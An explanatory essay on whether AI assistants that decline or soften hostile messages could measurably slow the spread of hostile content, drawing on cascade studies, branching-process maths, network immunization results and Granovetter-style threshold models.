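# Can AI assistants slow the spread of hostile content?

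## Cascades, hostile content and what an assistant can withhold

AI assistants use large language models to write, rewrite, summarise and send text at a person's request. Much of that text goes to other people, and some of it insults or threatens someone. An assistant that declines to help with such a message, or makes it milder, may remove one step in its spread. The question is whether many assistants doing this would noticeably reduce the spread of hostile messages, and how many it would take.

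Suppose someone posts in a residents' chat group that the families from one country who have moved into the area are filthy and that somebody ought to drive them out. A member who missed the day's messages asks an assistant for a summary. The assistant can repeat the insult, report that someone insulted the new families, or leave the post out. She may then ask it to forward the post to a second group or to write a reply attacking the poster. At each request, the post can reach more people, provoke something harsher, or stop there.

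### Cascades

A cascade is the chain of shares or replies that one original message sets off. The people or accounts in a network are its nodes, and each node is linked to those who see its messages. *Hatemongers ride on echo chambers to escalate hate speech diffusion* (2023) treats a cascade on Gab or Twitter as a tree, with the original post as the root and the reshares as its descendants. Researchers often have to rebuild this tree. Twitter's records linked every retweet directly to the original post, so Maarouf, Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022), in *The Virality of Hate Speech on Social Media*, inferred the real paths from the times of the retweets and from who followed whom.

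The size of a cascade is the number of messages in it (some studies count users instead). Its depth is the longest chain of reshares, and its breadth, in the simplest usage, is the number of reshares that come directly from the root. Structural virality combines depth and breadth in one number, the average distance between all pairs of messages in the tree:

v = (1 / n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j)

Here n is the number of messages, d(i, j) is the number of steps between messages i and j, and the sum runs over every ordered pair. If nine people reshare a post directly from its author, the tree is a star and v is 1.8. If the same nine reshare it one after another, the tree is a line and v is about 3.7. Both cascades have size ten, but stopping one reshare in the star removes only that reshare, while stopping the first reshare in the line removes all nine.

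A node can add to a cascade by amplifying a message, which means passing it on to people who had not seen it, or by escalating it, which means answering or rewriting it in a more hostile form. A restraining node does neither with hostile content, and it may be a person without an assistant. In *Modelling the Spread of Toxicity and Exploring its Mitigation on Online Social Networks*, Vaidya, Bhagat and colleagues (2025) measured something close to escalation on Twitter, Gab and the Indian platform Koo. They compared the average toxicity of each user's posts with that of the accounts from which the user received posts. They called users whose posts were much more toxic than what they received amplifiers, those whose posts were much less toxic attenuators, and the rest copycats. Amplifiers in this sense do not necessarily bring a message to more people. Nearly half of the users stayed in one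 category over time.

### Hostile, false and angry

Hostile content means messages that attack, demean or threaten a person or group. This is wider than hate speech, which the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* limits to attacks on people "on the basis of who they are", for example their religion, ethnicity or gender. The UN's working definition leaves out statements about states, public officials, religious leaders and tenets of faith. International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. Toxicity, which Vaidya and colleagues measured with an automated scoring tool, is looser still and covers rude or disrespectful comments likely to make people leave a discussion. A finding about one of these categories may not hold for the others.

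Whether content is hostile is a separate question from whether it is false. Wardle (2024), in *A Conceptual Analysis of the Overlaps and Differences between Hate Speech, Misinformation and Disinformation*, written for the United Nations, distinguishes misinformation, which people share in good faith, from disinformation, which they share to deceive. Hate speech is defined by its target. A wrong report that a bridge has closed harms no one's standing, but an accurate report of one man's conviction, posted with a call to drive out everyone of his nationality, is hostile and may contain no error. Falsehood and hate often occur together, since disinformation can be used to spread hate, but an assistant that only checks facts would have nothing to correct in the post about the "filthy" families.

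Angry content is not necessarily hostile. If one of the insulted families wrote a furious reply that attacked nobody, an assistant would be wrong to withhold it. In harder cases, people disagree about what counts as hostile.

### What assistants do with messages

*AI-Mediated Communication*, by Hancock, Naaman and Levy, defines the term in its title as communication between people in which an agent works for one of them by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages". *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025) takes up two of that paper's dimensions, magnitude (how much the AI changes a message) and autonomy (how far it acts without the sender's supervision). Autonomy matters most for restraint, because it determines whether anyone can notice and reverse what the assistant did.

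It is lowest when an assistant helps a user write. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* that LinkedIn for more than two years offered a button for improving posts, then discontinued it. The user of such a button reads the draft and can restore words the assistant removed.

An assistant may also relay or summarise what others wrote, as YouTube's video summaries do. A reader who sees only the summary does not know what it left out. A text can also be relayed many times. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), researchers wrote a post about a job change in five emotional versions, one of them angry, and sent each version through a chain of 100 AI agents, repeating this 100 times. Such a chain has no human in the middle who could restore or remove the original tone.

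Finally, an assistant may post as an agent with its own account. *MoltNet* (2026) found much less anger among agents on Moltbook, a site where AI agents write the posts and comments, than among human users of Reddit. No one has to read such an agent's messages before they are posted, so any restraint has to come from the model or its owner's instructions.

An assistant can show restraint in different ways. It can decline to pass the post on, by leaving it out of a summary or not forwarding it. It can soften the post, so that the second group learns of a complaint about the new families without the insult. Or it can refuse to write a hostile reply. Users can see a refusal and argue or go elsewhere, but they may not notice softening. Softening also leaves the chain intact, because a milder message still spreads, and it might even spread further. *Hatemongers ride on echo chambers* reports that,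 on all three networks it covers, the largest cascades tended to start from posts with little hate in them by users who were otherwise highly hateful. That is a correlation, and those users may have had keener followers, but it is a reason not to assume that milder wording means a smaller audience.

Rules for assistants sometimes treat writing content differently from relaying it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's summary of an early-2025 version of OpenAI's rules for its models, lists an instruction to avoid hateful content directed at protected groups. For some other sensitive material, such as gore, the same rules let a model transform text that it would not freely produce. A model might therefore refuse to write an insult but still summarise one faithfully.

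Withholding help, if it works, affects the message the user is trying to write, and doesn't require the assistant to change the user's mind. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried the more ambitious approach of changing minds by inviting 893 people who had recently posted toxic comments on Reddit to talk with a chatbot. They saw no significant change in toxic behaviour over the following month.

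Platforms have other tools. The EU's Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, uses "recommender system" for the automated ranking that suggests or prioritises what a platform's users see. "Content moderation" covers a provider's measures against illegal content or breaches of its terms, including demotion, removal and account suspension. When a platform removes the post about the new families, it disappears for everyone, and when the platform ranks it lower, fewer people see it. An assistant's refusal affects only one request by one user. The post stays up, and the user can still copy it by hand. This distinction is less clear when the platform also supplies the assistant, as X does with its "Explain this post" feature, because one company then controls both the feed and the assistant.

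### The firebreak comparison

Firefighters slow or stop a wildfire by clearing a continuous strip of ground down to bare soil, wide enough that the fire runs out of fuel at its edge. If they cleared the same area in scattered patches, the fire could burn between the patches. Assistants that decline to pass on hostile posts look more like the patches, because their users are scattered across the network and don't form a continuous barrier.

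*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated crowd whose members were played by language models. Alarm spread through the crowd from a starting point, and the paper reports that a calm minority "modestly dampens, but does not prevent" the panic around it. The result changed with the language model used, and the paper warns against treating the simulation as a model of human crowds.

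Scattered clearing still helps, because it reduces the fuel, and enough of it disconnects the remaining vegetation. A social network also differs from a hillside in that some nodes have a handful of links and others have millions, so restraint at one well-placed node may be as effective as a long cleared strip. How much scattered restraint is enough depends on the reproduction number, the average number of further shares that one share causes, and on whether people share after a single exposure or only after several contacts have shared.

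### Six premises

The case for expecting assistants to reduce the spread of hostile content rests on six premises.

1. Hostile content travels through chains of individual decisions. If a feed puts the original post directly before most of its readers, there are few chains to break. Huang (2026), in *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, traced hateful cascades on the social network Bluesky. In three of them, direct reshares of the original made up 84–93% of the cascade. In three others the figure was 18–44%, and the longest chains ran to between 24 and 38 steps.

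2. Prevented shares also prevent the shares that would have followed. This holds only as far as the people further along would not have met the post by another route. If a neighbour forwards it to the second group an hour later, the assistant has gained an hour.

3. Assistants are present at enough of those decisions. Reposting takes one tap and needs no assistant. Even people who have suggestions in front of them may ignore them: Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, gave AI message suggestions to people discussing politics in an experiment with 711 participants, and many adopted few or none. Suggestions that took the other members' views into account still made the discussions more positive, so partial use can count for something.

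4. Assistants cool what passes through them. In a pilot, Huang asked language models to play a given user and decide whether to reshare a post. They reshared 0–5% of the time when the post was hateful and 92% when it was benign. Refusals became rarer once Huang asked instead for the probability that such a user would reshare. The restraint therefore depended partly on the wording of the request.

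5. Users do not go round them. Someone whose assistant declines can type the message, or turn to another tool or platform. This is displacement, and a refusal that leads to it has prevented nothing.

6. What assistants stop is mostly hostile and not legitimate anger. People also share a hostile post to condemn it or to warn others.

The first and last of these conflict in Huang's data. In the three star-shaped cascades, at least 97% of the resharers took a hostile stance. In the three with long chains, where withholding one share could prevent the most later ones, only 0.9% to 20.4% did, and there was substantial counter-speech. An assistant that blocked every reshare in those long chains would mostly have stopped people who were not hostile. This pattern counts against the argument, although six cascades with stances labelled by a language model cannot establish a rule.

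The effects of presence, cooling and workarounds also multiply. If assistants are present at half of the decisions to share something hostile and hold back half of the messages they handle, but users get around half of the refusals, the assistants prevent one hostile share in eight.

### What would count as a measurable effect

The most obvious measure of slower spread is a smaller mean cascade, but the mean depends heavily on a few large cascades, and most posts never spread. Of the 25,219 Twitter cascades that Maarouf and colleagues collected, at least half consisted of the original post alone, while the mean size was 3.51. Hateful posts drew 22.10 retweets on average, against 2.73 for normal ones. If ninety-nine of a hundred posts get no reshares and one gets 400, the mean size is 5. Halving the reshares of the one large cascade lowers the mean to 3 but leaves the median at 1.

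The same unevenness makes a change in the mean hard to detect. The standard deviation in that Twitter collection was 58.45, nearly seventeen times the mean. A trial would need about 435,000 cascades in each group to detect a 10% fall in the mean, by the usual formula for comparing two averages (5% significance, 80% power). On some platforms there is also little spread to prevent. In *Spread of hate speech in online social media* (2018), which studied Gab, the average post by a hateful user involved 1.27 users, including the author. If no one else had spread these posts, that average would have fallen by only 0.27.

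A second measure is the number of very large cascades, say, above a thousand shares. These reach the most people, and the effect of a modest cut in onward sharing might be noticeable there first. But they are rare, so a study has to run for a long time or cover a whole platform to count enough of them.

Where assistants soften drafts or refuse to write insults, the natural effect to look for is a less hostile tone in replies, which can occur even if the original post reaches just as many people. Researchers usually measure tone with an average toxicity score, as Vaidya and colleagues did when they simulated "peace-bots", accounts added to a network to lower the toxicity its users encounter. This average can fall because mild messages were added, even if the number of insults stays the same, so a study of replies should also count the hostile ones.

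## When one exposure is enough: random and targeted restraint

People forward some messages the first time they see them. A member of the residents' group reads the post about the new families, agrees with it and forwards it straight away, without waiting to see what her neighbours do. Network researchers call this simple contagion, because a single exposure can be enough, as it can with a cold. The standard mathematics for it is the theory of branching processes.

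### How a small cut can become a large one

Let R be the reproduction number. The original post then leads to R shares on average, those lead to R² more, and those to R³. Counting the original, the expected size of the cascade is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

as long as R is below 1. Gomez, Junior and Rodriguez (2023), in *The impact of effective participation in stopping misinformation*, apply this model to false messages. In their version, anyone who passes a message on exposes a random number of others, each of whom passes it on with the same probability. R is that probability multiplied by the average number exposed. If R is 1 or less, the cascade is certain to die out. Above 1 it may still die out by chance, but it may also go on growing.

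Now let assistants prevent a random fraction q of the shares that would otherwise happen. Each share then causes (1 − q)R others, and the expected size falls to 1 / (1 − (1 − q)R). With q at 10%, the formula gives these values:

| R | Mean size without restraint | Mean size with 10% of shares prevented | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 1.37 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 | 47% |
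| 0.95 | 20 | 6.9 | 66% |

The same minority barely reduces the average cascade at R = 0.3 but cuts it by two thirds at R = 0.95, because preventing a share also prevents the shares that would have followed from it. An average share accounts for 1 / (1 − R) messages, including itself, which is about 1.4 at R = 0.3 and 20 at R = 0.95.

Assistants have to prevent a fraction 1/R − 1 of shares to halve the mean cascade size. This is about 5% at R = 0.95, 11% at R = 0.9 and 100% at R = 0.5. Below 0.5, restraint cannot halve the mean, because the original post makes up more than half of the average cascade. In the earlier example, where assistants prevented one hostile share in eight because of gaps in use and workarounds, the mean would fall from 10 to 4.7 at R = 0.9 but only from 1.43 to 1.36 at R = 0.3.

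Preventing some shares reduces the number of large cascades more than it reduces the mean cascade size. Suppose the number of further shares each message causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of many independent and individually unlikely events. At R = 0.9, about 1.7% of cascades exceed 100 messages. Preventing 10% of shares lowers that to about 0.2%, a ninefold drop, while the mean only halves. Real sharing is more uneven. Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020), in *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, found that most retweets caused no further retweets and a few caused very many. A post from an account with a huge following can be shared more than 100 times directly, and preventing some of the later shares does little about that.

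If R is above 1, restraint stops the growth only when (1 − q)R drops below 1, which requires

q > 1 − 1/R

At R = 1.2 this is 17%, and at R = 2 it is 50%. Vaccination targets follow the same logic. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham) gives 95% as the coverage needed against measles, which corresponds to an R of 20 by this formula.

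Restraint can help even if it leaves R above the threshold of 1. Suppose everyone who shares a post exposes exactly two people, each of whom shares it with probability 0.6, so that R is 1.2. By the theorem that Gomez and colleagues use, 56% of cascades take off. If assistants prevent 10% of shares, R falls to 1.08 and only 27% of cascades take off.

The branching model fits recorded cascades fairly well. Gleeson and colleagues tested it on 7,736 retweet trees about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and 39,547 trees of tweets containing web links. Over the generations with enough data, the average number of retweets per retweet stayed roughly constant, at 0.46 for the referendum and 0.90 for the links, a collection that over-represents large cascades. At those values of R, preventing 10% of shares would reduce mean cascade size by 8% for the referendum and 47% for the links. Neither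 collection was chosen for hostility, so these figures show only that restraint by a small minority can have either a small or a large effect on ordinary sharing.

The model's weakest assumption is that every share reaches new people. *Information Cascades in Feed-based Networks of Users with Limited Attention* (2015) reports, for several hashtags, the average number of copies sent to each account reached, which was 1.1 for #bestbuds and 12.1 for #GoHawks. If someone would receive twelve copies and assistants stop a tenth of them, about eleven still arrive, and in simple contagion one is enough. Where audiences overlap this much, the formula overstates the effect of restraint.

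With overlap, it also matters whether the same people always decline. It doesn't matter in a network without loops, where *Percolation on complex networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the same threshold for large-scale spread whether one removes a random fraction of nodes or the same fraction of links. But if twelve copies of an insult reach a person who never forwards insults, that person blocks all twelve. An assistant that catches 90% of copies would let at least one of the twelve through 72% of the time, if its misses were independent.

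Gomez and colleagues also modelled people who not only stay silent on receiving the message but also get the sender to stop passing it on. With two potential recipients per sender and R at 0.9, the mean cascade shrinks from 10 to 2.9. If more than half of the population does this, every cascade dies out, however many contacts people have. Assistants should not be credited with an effect of this size. When the group member's assistant declines to forward the post about the new families, the neighbour who sent it to her keeps sending it to others, and only someone who objects to him might stop that.

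### Why hubs defeat random restraint

In the calculations so far, assistants prevented shares at random and nobody's position in the network mattered. But a few nodes, known as hubs, have far more links than the rest, and messages tend to find them. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, explain that a node with k links is k times as likely to be somebody's contact as a node with one link. If one follows a random link, the node at the end therefore has, on average,

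(mean of k²) / (mean of k)

links, which is more than the plain mean whenever some nodes have more links than others. This is why most people's friends have more friends than they do.

In a network where 99 of every 100 people have 10 links and the other has 1,000, the mean is about 20. But half of all links lead to one of these hubs, so the person at the end of a random link has about 507 links on average. If 1% of those who receive a hostile post share it with all their contacts, R is about 5.1. Random restraint would have to cover about 80% of people to bring R below 1. If only the hubs (1% of people) held back, R would fall below 0.05.

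A hub's contribution to R grows roughly with the square of its number of links. A hub with a hundred times as many links as an ordinary person has a hundred times the chance of receiving the post, and if it shares the post, it reaches a hundred times as many people.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani worked out the extreme case in *Immunization of complex networks*. They studied scale-free networks, in which the proportion of nodes with k links falls off as a power of k. When the exponent is between 2 and 3, the largest hubs keep getting larger as the network grows, and the mean of k² increases without limit. In their model, taken from epidemiology, infected nodes infect their neighbours at one rate and recover at another, and can then be infected again. The symbol λ stands for the infection rate divided by the recovery rate. The model fits people who keep getting drawn back into a quarrel better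 than people who share a post once, but hubs have much the same effect in models without reinfection.

An infection persists in this model if λ exceeds (mean of k) / (mean of k²). Blocking a random fraction r of nodes has the same effect as multiplying λ by 1 − r, so the infection dies out only if

1 − r < (1/λ) × (mean of k) / (mean of k²)

As the network grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the required r approaches 100%. In an infinite scale-free network, no randomly chosen share below 100% is large enough.

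The result is a little weaker in real networks because they are finite. The paper's simulations used Barabási–Albert networks, which grow by adding nodes one at a time. Each new node links to m existing nodes and is more likely to link to those that already have many links, so every node has at least m links and the mean is 2m. With m = 3 and λ = 0.25, as in the simulations, the paper's approximation for finite networks gives a critical fraction of about 81% for a million nodes and 87% for a billion. In a comparison network where everyone had about six links, immunizing roughly 38.5% of nodes at random was enough.

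These thresholds are for eliminating an infection, and a method that cannot eliminate it may still reduce it. On a map of the Internet with 6,313 nodes, immunizing a random quarter of the nodes cut the infection's prevalence by less than half. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani treat this as evidence against random immunization, but a reduction close to that size would be a very good result for someone who only hoped for a measurable drop in hostile content.

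People chose whether to use antivirus software in the 1990s, and its record fits this picture. In *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani describe virus reports from February 1996 to March 2000. Two common types of virus had a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months, even though protection against a new virus usually reached the market within days or weeks. Yet the viruses that survived typically infected no more than about one computer in 1,000. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani attribute this combination of long survival and low prevalence to hubs in the networks through which the viruses spread.

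### Blocking the hubs first

Targeted immunization means blocking the best-connected nodes first. For Barabási–Albert networks, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that the critical fraction is then approximately

r ≈ exp(−2 / (mλ))

where m is again the minimum number of links and λ the infection rate divided by the recovery rate. With m = 3 and λ = 0.25 this gives 7%. In the simulations the infection disappeared at about 16%, more than twice the predicted value but still far below what random immunization needs. In the comparison network without hubs, targeting brought no gain at all.

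Part of the gap between 7% and 16% probably comes from the approximation, which assumes that every blocked node has far more links than the minimum of three. But by the paper's formula relating the share of nodes blocked to the link cutoff, blocking 16% of nodes means blocking everyone with more than seven or eight links, including many people who wouldn't normally be considered hubs.

The formula is also very sensitive to λ. With m = 3, the critical fraction is 0.13% at λ = 0.1 and 26% at λ = 0.5. Restraining a few hubs could therefore be enough to stop a message that spreads weakly, but not one that spreads easily.

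The people with the most links are not always the best ones to block. Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2015), in *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, review evidence that in several real networks, spread from a densely interlinked core goes further than spread from a hub outside it. The outlying hub reaches many people, but few of them pass anything on. Yet blocking one member of the core may also achieve little, because the message has many other routes through it.

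### Finding hubs without a map

Targeting requires knowing how many links everyone has, and outsiders rarely know this for a whole social network. Cohen and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need this information, called acquaintance immunization. It picks people at random, asks each to name a random contact, and immunizes that contact. Since a node with k links is k times as likely to be named as a node with one link, hubs are named disproportionately often. In the network where one person in 100 has 1,000 links, about half of the people named would be hubs.

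In scale-free networks with exponents between 2 and 3, this lowers the critical fraction from nearly 100% to about 25%. Reaching that fraction requires questioning many more people, because many of them name the same hub. At an exponent of 2.5, about 81% of the population would have to be questioned, or about 40% if each person named more than one contact. Better information improves the results further, as in a version described by Pastor-Satorras and colleagues in which people name their best-connected contact. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) reports that a method using only local information works practically as well as full targeting.

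Costa and Ferreira (2019), in *Non massive immunization to contain spreading on complex networks*, tested both strategies in simulations on 42 real networks. Targeting did better overall. Acquaintance immunization worked less well where hubs link mostly to other hubs, because ordinary people then have few hubs among their contacts. The Facebook and Flickr networks had this structure, so the method's advantage may be smaller on social platforms than the theory suggests.

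They also found that ending the spread often takes far fewer blocked nodes than breaking the network into pieces. In a network linking Japanese words that occur next to each other, acquaintance immunization ended the spread by blocking 2.4% of the nodes, while breaking up the network took 32%. Scattered restraint can therefore work without forming a continuous barrier like a firebreak. But the simulated infection was only moderately contagious, with a tenth of the nodes infected at any given time before immunization.

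### When a hub contacts only a few people at a time

All of these results assume that a hub passes the infection along all of its links. An e-mail worm that sends itself to everyone in an address book does this, and so does a public post if the platform shows it to every follower. But a person with 1,000 contacts and a person with 20 might each forward an insult by private message to five of them.

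Zhou, Liu and colleagues simulated this kind of spread in *Behaviors of susceptible-infected epidemics on scale-free networks with identical infectivity*. In each time step, every infected node contacted the same number of neighbours, however many it had. Their examples of such limits include early Gmail users, who could send a limited number of invitations, and salespeople, who have to phone each customer. They used Barabási–Albert networks of 5,000 nodes and immunized the best-connected 0.1%, 0.5% or 1%. In the standard model, immunizing even 0.1% slowed the spread markedly. When the number of contacts was fixed, immunization changed the growth rate only slightly. Infected nodes never recovered, so the results concern the speed of an outbreak, not its final size.

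Targeting hubs still has some advantage when everyone contacts the same number of people, as a rough calculation shows. A hub is still more likely to receive the message, but it no longer passes it to more people than anyone else does, so its weight is proportional to its number of links instead of the square of that number. In a Barabási–Albert network, the best-connected fraction r of nodes has about √r of all links, by the approximation in Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani. Blocking the top 1% therefore stops about 10% of contacts, as much as blocking a random 10% of nodes would. In the network with one hub per 100 people, restraint by the hubs would cut R by half when everyone makes the same number of contacts, compared with 99% when hubs broadcast.

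Limited attention can reduce the influence of hubs even on a public platform. Gleeson and colleagues compared two explanations of who retweets. In one, every user who receives a tweet is equally likely to pass it on. In the other, the probability is inversely proportional to the number of accounts the user follows, because someone who follows thousands of accounts has less attention for each tweet. The second explanation fitted the retweet data better. Under this explanation, hubs receive more messages but are less likely to share each one, so following a hundred times as many accounts doesn't make a user more likely to share a given message. Anything a hub does share still reaches a very large audience, so restraint by hubs still slows the spread more than restraint by others, but the difference is smaller than the standard model implies.

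Assistants seem more likely to be involved in private messages than in one-tap reposts, since a message has to be written or at least addressed. If so, they would mostly be used where hubs matter least. Targeting would help less there, but most of the disadvantage of random placement would also disappear. When each person has a fixed number of contacts, the unattainably high thresholds of scale-free networks no longer apply, and q again only has to exceed 1 − 1/R.

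### Would assistants sit on hubs?

Users adopt assistants for their own reasons, and nobody assigns them to the best-connected people. For public posts, the result depends on which users adopt one. In the network with one hub per 100 people, if a tenth of hubs and a tenth of everyone else used a restraining assistant, R would fall from 5.1 to 4.6. If half of the hubs and nobody else used one, R would fall to 2.6, even though only one person in 200 would be restrained.

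If people adopt assistants regardless of how many connections they have, the effect is the same as random immunization. Adoption by recommendation would work better, because people who recommend an assistant to a contact are in effect following the procedure that Cohen and colleagues proposed, which disproportionately reaches hubs. The bias toward hubs need not be strong. In one variant, Costa and Ferreira made a named contact less likely to be immunized the more links it had, so hubs were over-represented only in proportion to roughly the square root of their number of links. Immunizing about 10% of nodes this way still gave large synthetic scale-free networks a threshold below which infections died out, which random immunization cannot do.

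Hubs may also be less likely than others to use an assistant that restrains them. An account with a million followers may have staff to write its posts, and if hostility attracts the followers, its owner has a reason to avoid any tool that tones it down. The network models show why data on assistant use need to measure hubs separately. If hubs behave differently from everyone else, the proportion of the whole population using assistants is a poor guide to their effect on public posts.

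Assistants have one advantage over a vaccine, which protects a person all the time. An assistant handles each request separately and may have access to the list of recipients, so a developer could set a stricter rule for a hostile message to 500 people than for the same message to one friend. This would restrain the messages that reach the most people without requiring a map of the network, but it would not affect a public post that the user writes without the assistant.

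Even on a network without hubs, the number of users can overstate an assistant's effect. The formulas for random restraint assume that the people who hold back would otherwise have shared as much hostile content as everyone else. But people who accept an assistant that declines to insult others may rarely insult anyone. Suppose 10% of people use such an assistant, but they would have made only 2% of the hostile shares. Then q is at most 2%, and at R = 0.9 the mean cascade falls from 10 to 8.5 at best, rather than to the 5.3 expected if q were 10%.

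## When people wait for others: thresholds and complex contagion

Another member of the residents' group reads the post about the new families and adds an insult only after three neighbours have posted theirs. She agreed with the post from the start, but she didn't want to be the only one to say so. Her threshold is three, and spread among people who wait for several others to act first is called complex contagion.

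An assistant that prevents one hostile post in such a group also removes one of the examples that others are waiting for. This can keep many others from posting, or it can make no difference to them if they have already seen as many examples as they need.

### One refusal in a crowd

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. In a riot, for example, the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. He imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds from 0 to 99, one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

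Granovetter then changed one person's threshold from 1 to 2. The instigator still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

Suppose instead that one person in the original crowd refuses to riot whatever the others do. If her threshold would have been j, the j people with lower thresholds riot, but the next person needs j + 1 people to be rioting first, so the riot stops growing. A refuser picked at random is equally likely to have any threshold from 0 to 99, so one refusal cuts the expected size of the riot from 100 to 49.5. With ten random refusers, the expected size is about 8, because the riot stops at the lowest of their thresholds.

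The size of the riot depends heavily on who refuses. If one person refuses, the riot shrinks to 74.5 people on average when that person is chosen at random from the more reluctant half of the crowd, and to 24.5 when they are from the more eager half. If assistants with restraint appeal mainly to people who would have joined late or not at all, most of the riot will still happen.

Refusal rarely stops the riot in a different crowd of the same size. Suppose two people have each threshold from 0 to 49. If one of the two instigators refuses, the other still breaks the window, which is enough for both people with threshold 1. That makes three rioters, one more than the people with threshold 2 need. Whichever person refuses, the other 99 all riot. If two random people refuse, the riot fails only if they are the two instigators, a chance of 1 in 4,950. Even if each person has a 10% chance of refusing,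 the riot fails only about 1.2% of the time, and otherwise about 90 people take part.

Unlike the first crowd, the second has slack, meaning that at almost every step more people have joined than the next person needs to see before joining. Restraining some people in a crowd with slack removes their own contributions and hardly anything else.

Thresholds in a real crowd probably bunch around an average. Granovetter modeled this case with a rule that applies to any crowd in which everyone sees everyone else. The share of people taking part at the next moment equals the share whose thresholds are no higher than current participation. In a crowd of 100 people with normally distributed thresholds and a mean of 25, no more than about six people riot if the standard deviation is below roughly 12.2, but nearly everyone riots if it is just above that value.

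Random refusal can produce the same kind of jump. When thresholds have a standard deviation of 13, Granovetter's rule gives a riot of nearly 100 people. If 15% of the crowd refuse to join, the other 85 people still riot, so the refusals remove little more than the refusers themselves. If 17% refuse, the riot stops at about six people.

### Accidents and the size of the group

These calculations assume a crowd that would have rioted if nobody had refused. An assistant can't be credited with stopping a riot that would have died out anyway, and the evenly graded crowd would rarely have rioted. Granovetter considered a city with evenly spread thresholds in which groups of 100 form at random. More than half of these groups would produce one rioter or none, because they happen to have nobody with threshold 0 or nobody with threshold 1. In his simulations, giving friends more influence than strangers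 also usually reduced the riot of 100 to a single rioter.

People also don't follow their thresholds exactly. Someone may post an insult too early because she is drunk, or stay silent because she is busy. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added such errors to Granovetter's model and allowed people to drop out again. They simulated groups of 100 people whose thresholds were normally distributed with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds strictly, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With an average error rate of only 3%, all of them reached nearly everyone within about 25 steps, because somebody always acted before their threshold was met and kept the cascade from stopping.

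In the evenly graded crowd with one missing threshold, errors left the average turnout unchanged at about half. But they made outcomes cluster around that average instead of ranging from almost nobody to almost everybody.

Group size also changed the result. Cascades in groups of 1,000 got past their gaps within ten steps, but groups of ten remained unpredictable even with errors, because they have wider gaps and fewer people who might act out of turn. One restrained member is therefore more likely to be decisive in a chat group of a dozen neighbours than under a public post with thousands of readers. In this model, though, anyone could make an error, whereas a node that never shares hostile content won't share it by mistake. If many people restrain themselves permanently, errors by the rest may not be enough to carry a cascade past the gaps.

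### Vulnerable nodes

Everyone in Granovetter's square can see everyone else. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) placed people in a network where each person sees only their own contacts and acts once a certain fraction of them has acted. If that fraction is 20%, a person with five contacts or fewer acts as soon as one of them does. Someone with six contacts acts only after two of them have, because one in six is less than 20%. Watts called people who act after a single contact does vulnerable, and everyone else stable.

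When a single person starts something in a large random network, hardly anyone nearby has two active contacts, so the spread must begin among vulnerable nodes, which need only one active contact to act. Watts defined a global cascade as one that reaches a nonzero fraction of even an infinitely large network. He showed that it can occur only if vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that extends through the network. Once that cluster has acted, many stable nodes have several active contacts and follow. In his simulations, global cascades reached almost all of the connected network, even when the vulnerable cluster was small.

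This happens only when the average number of contacts per person falls within a certain range. If people have too few contacts, the network splits into disconnected groups and nothing spreads far. If they have too many, one active contact is a small fraction of the total, so almost nobody is vulnerable. In Watts's simulations with 1,000 nodes and a threshold of 0.18, the range ran from about 1.05 to about 6.14 contacts.

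Spread is hard to measure at the upper end because nearly every cascade there dies almost at once, but very occasionally one takes over the entire network. Watts saw this once in 1,000 trials, and no one could have predicted it from the starting node. A researcher who followed a few hundred hostile posts on such a network would probably conclude that they don't spread.

Watts's neighbours are the sources a person takes into account when making a decision. People may follow hundreds of accounts on a social platform but consider only a few sources when deciding whether to insult a family down the road, so a mean of five or six contacts may not be too low.

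### Adding nodes that never share

In Watts's model, everyone acts once enough of their contacts have acted. Ruan, Iñiguez and colleagues (2015), in *Kinetics of social contagion*, added blocked nodes, a randomly chosen fraction r that never act. These were meant to represent people who refuse on principle to adopt a technology, but a node that never passes on hostile content fits the definition equally well.

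For a random network with a mean of z contacts and a threshold of 0.2, their condition for a global cascade from a single starting node comes down to

(1 − r) × z × P(X ≤ 3) > 1

where X is a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean z. The product z × P(X ≤ 3) can be understood step by step. A person at the end of a link has, besides the contact at the other end, a Poisson number of further contacts with mean z. She is vulnerable if there are no more than four of these. If she is, she can carry the spread to all of them, and if she isn't, she carries it to none. Averaged over everyone a link might lead to, the number of onward links is z × P(X ≤ 3).

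This average plays the part of the reproduction number R, and the critical blocked fraction is again 1 − 1/R:

| Mean contacts (z) | z × P(X ≤ 3) | Blocked fraction at which global cascades end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.94 | 48% |
| 4 | 1.73 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 5.5 | 1.11 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.91 | none needed |

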